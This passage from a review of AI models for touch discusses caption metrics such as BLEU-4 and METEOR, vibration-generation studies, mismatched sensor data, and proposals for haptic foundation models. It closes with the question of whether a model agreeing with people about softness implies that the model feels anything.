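The study also compared the model's captions with people's by counting shared words. BLEU-4 rewards matching runs of up to four words, and METEOR matches individual words more flexibly. These measures can fail badly for touch. "A steady, strong buzz" and "a steady, weak buzz" share most of their words but describe different sensations. In one example, the model wrote about an alarm clock where people had written about a ringing phone. A person would see the resemblance, but the two phrases have no words in common.

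The model's captions about emotion had the highest BLEU-4 score, but people gave the highest ratings to its captions about physical sensation. *HapticLLaMA* suggests that the emotional captions scored well because the human captions about emotion were more alike. People may have fewer words to choose from when naming an emotion.

A model can also get a good part of the score without any vibration data. GPT-4.5, given only the instructions and a few examples, had a METEOR score of 28. A small Llama model trained on captions without vibrations scored 24, and one that also received vibration tokens scored 35. The finished HapticLLaMA scored 60. The vibration data clearly helped, but comparing 24 with 35 gives a fairer estimate of its effect than comparing 28 with 60, because the finished model also had much more training.

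### Whether words and vibrations fit together

Other systems do the reverse and turn a description into a vibration. In *HapticLDM*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) first had twenty people rate, from 1 to 5, how well existing descriptions fitted their own vibrations and those of similar descriptions.

| Description | Right vibration | Wrong vibration | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action, such as an engine starting | 3.44 | 2.40 | 1.04 |
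| Strong emotion | 3.23 | 2.98 | 0.25 |
| Abstract idea | 2.76 | 2.12 | 0.64 |
| Mild emotion | 2.68 | 2.33 | 0.35 |

Even for actions, people found the right vibration only moderately convincing, and for strong emotions they barely preferred it to the wrong one. There were only five descriptions of each kind, and some of the wrong vibrations may have suited the description too. Still, the result is a reason for caution about testing a model's judgment against captions. If people can't match a caption to its vibration, a model that also fails hasn't necessarily misjudged the vibration.

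In the main experiment, 30 people, ten of them specialists, felt vibrations through virtual-reality controllers. They compared HapticLDM with an older system, HapticGen, on 25 descriptions, without knowing which system made each vibration. HapticLDM scored 3.86 out of 5 for expressiveness, compared with 2.54 for HapticGen, and also scored higher for satisfaction and realism.

The participants also voted on whether each vibration suited its description. The paper gives two acceptance rates for HapticLDM's vibrations, more than 70 percent in one place and 50 percent in another. HapticGen's rate was 40.5 percent, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Xiong and colleagues also found that people were more easily satisfied when a description was vague, such as "a rhythmic heartbeat", which can fit both a slow and a fast pulse.

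These people were rating a generator. To test a model as a judge, a researcher would give it the same vibrations, ask it for the same ratings and compare its ratings with theirs. Neither vibration study did this, and the published tests of UniTouch, Splash and TouchThinker compare the models' answers with labels or texts, not with ratings from people who had just felt the objects.

### Recordings that don't fit together

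Such a comparison would be easier if researchers could pool their touch data, but sensors have no common format. Even camera-based sensors differ in their gel, lighting and camera, so the same object produces different images. A basic version of UniTouch trained on one dataset named the right material 43.1 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 21.4 percent when Yang and colleagues added data from other sensors, and rose to 52.7 percent only after they told the model which sensor had made each recording and drew most of each training batch from a single dataset.

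The problem is worse for sensors that don't use cameras. *The Potential of Haptic Foundation Models* points out that their readings differ in physical units, sampling rate and number of channels. Sensors also wear out, so one device's readings for the same object can drift over time.

Touch data are scarce because someone has to touch every object with a sensor. TouchThinker's collection is one of the largest, with about a million frames, but it covers only 415 objects. One of its nine sources, with 70 household objects, supplies 69 percent of the frames. A model can learn little about other objects from many frames of the same one.

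The signal also depends on how the hand moves. Qian, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Guided Multimodal Texture Authoring via Generative Models*, simulate the vibration of a tool sliding over a surface with

y[n] = a₁(f, v) y[n − 1] + a₂(f, v) y[n − 2] + … + noise.

Each new value in the vibration signal is a weighted sum of earlier values plus random noise. The weights and the strength of the noise depend on force and speed. Each of the 100 materials in the dataset therefore needs 18 sets of weights for different combinations of force and speed, as well as recordings of taps at 13 speeds. A single stroke captures a small part of this. If the recording doesn't include force and speed, a model can't tell whether a stronger vibration comes from a rougher surface or a faster hand.

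Text describing how materials feel is also scarce, so researchers have again turned to language models. Qian and colleagues had GPT-5 write five captions for each material with the help of pictures. This is a reasonable way to build a design tool, but a model can't learn from these captions about differences that people can feel but not see.

People also use words such as "rough" differently, depending on the context and their experience. One remedy is to fix the ends of the scale, as in the same study, where people's ratings were placed on a line between two real materials. "Closer to felt than to sandpaper" leaves less room for disagreement than "4 out of 10". This can't remove every difference, since people may have different skin or press differently, but it would give a model a clearer target.

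### The case for haptic foundation models

*The Potential of Haptic Foundation Models* sets out the optimists' case that touch will follow language and vision, where models trained on very large and varied datasets now handle many tasks. A haptic foundation model would learn from many sensors at once, represent their signals in a shared embedding space, and adapt to new tasks with little extra training.

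Several developments make it plausible that a model could judge how something feels from touch-sensor data. Camera-based sensors let researchers reuse encoders from computer vision. Simulators can produce touch recordings without wearing out hardware, and people can collect data with portable sensors and gloves, without a robot. Datasets are also growing. FoTa, for example, has 3.08 million images from 13 camera-based sensors.

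A language model learns by predicting the next word. The proposed haptic model would learn by predicting the next touch signal from the current one and a planned movement, such as opening a gripper by two millimetres. The recording already contains the right answer, so nobody has to write captions. To predict well, the model would have to represent stiffness and friction in some form, because they determine what happens next.

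This would ease the shortage of text, and it treats movement as part of the signal instead of a nuisance. But it would not supply human ratings, so a model could predict exactly how a pillow pushes back and still not know which pillows people call soft. The article's comparison of existing touch encoders covers force, slipping and relative movement, which are physical quantities. Still, a good encoder might greatly reduce the number of ratings needed, because the model would only have to learn how people's words relate to properties it already represents.

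The authors describe most of these abilities as goals for research, not as things that current models can do.

### Better sensors, or a body?

People's ratings depend partly on features of the human hand, such as its warmth. A metal cup at room temperature feels colder than a wooden one because metal draws heat from warm skin faster, but an infrared camera would show the same temperature for both. In one published example, DOVE described a metal object as room temperature, which is correct but probably not how a person would say it felt. A fingertip sensor heated to skin temperature could measure the heat it loses to an object, which would give the model the missing information without the rest of a body.

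Judgments that depend on movement are harder. A gel picture would probably not distinguish the small, yielding spheres from the large, stiff ones that people could tell apart only by pressing, but readings of force and finger position could. Those readings could come from someone else's hand, but the model would then be limited to the presses that person chose to make. For some judgments, it may need to control a hand itself, though not necessarily a human one.

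Qualities that involve the whole body may be the hardest to judge. Whether a chair is comfortable depends on the weight and shape of the person in it, and on how their back feels after an hour. A sensor in the seat records only part of this. A model could also be given the sitter's measurements and a record of their posture, but nobody can yet record muscle effort and discomfort as easily as a camera records a room. A model might still learn to predict people's judgments of comfort from many of their reports, so it is too early to conclude that only something with a human body could make these judgments.

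A model could agree with people about softness whether or not it felt anything, so agreement would not be evidence of feeling. A kitchen scale, for example, can put bags of flour in order of weight without feeling any of them as heavy. DOVE begins its descriptions with "After touch, I feel", but its training answers came from GPT-4 and scripts. Similarly, HapticLLaMA's captions about anxiety imitate captions that people wrote.

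Someone who thinks that concepts are grounded in bodily experience could reply that a model without such experience will agree with people only on familiar objects. Researchers can test this prediction by having people and models rate materials that are new to both and comparing the ratings.
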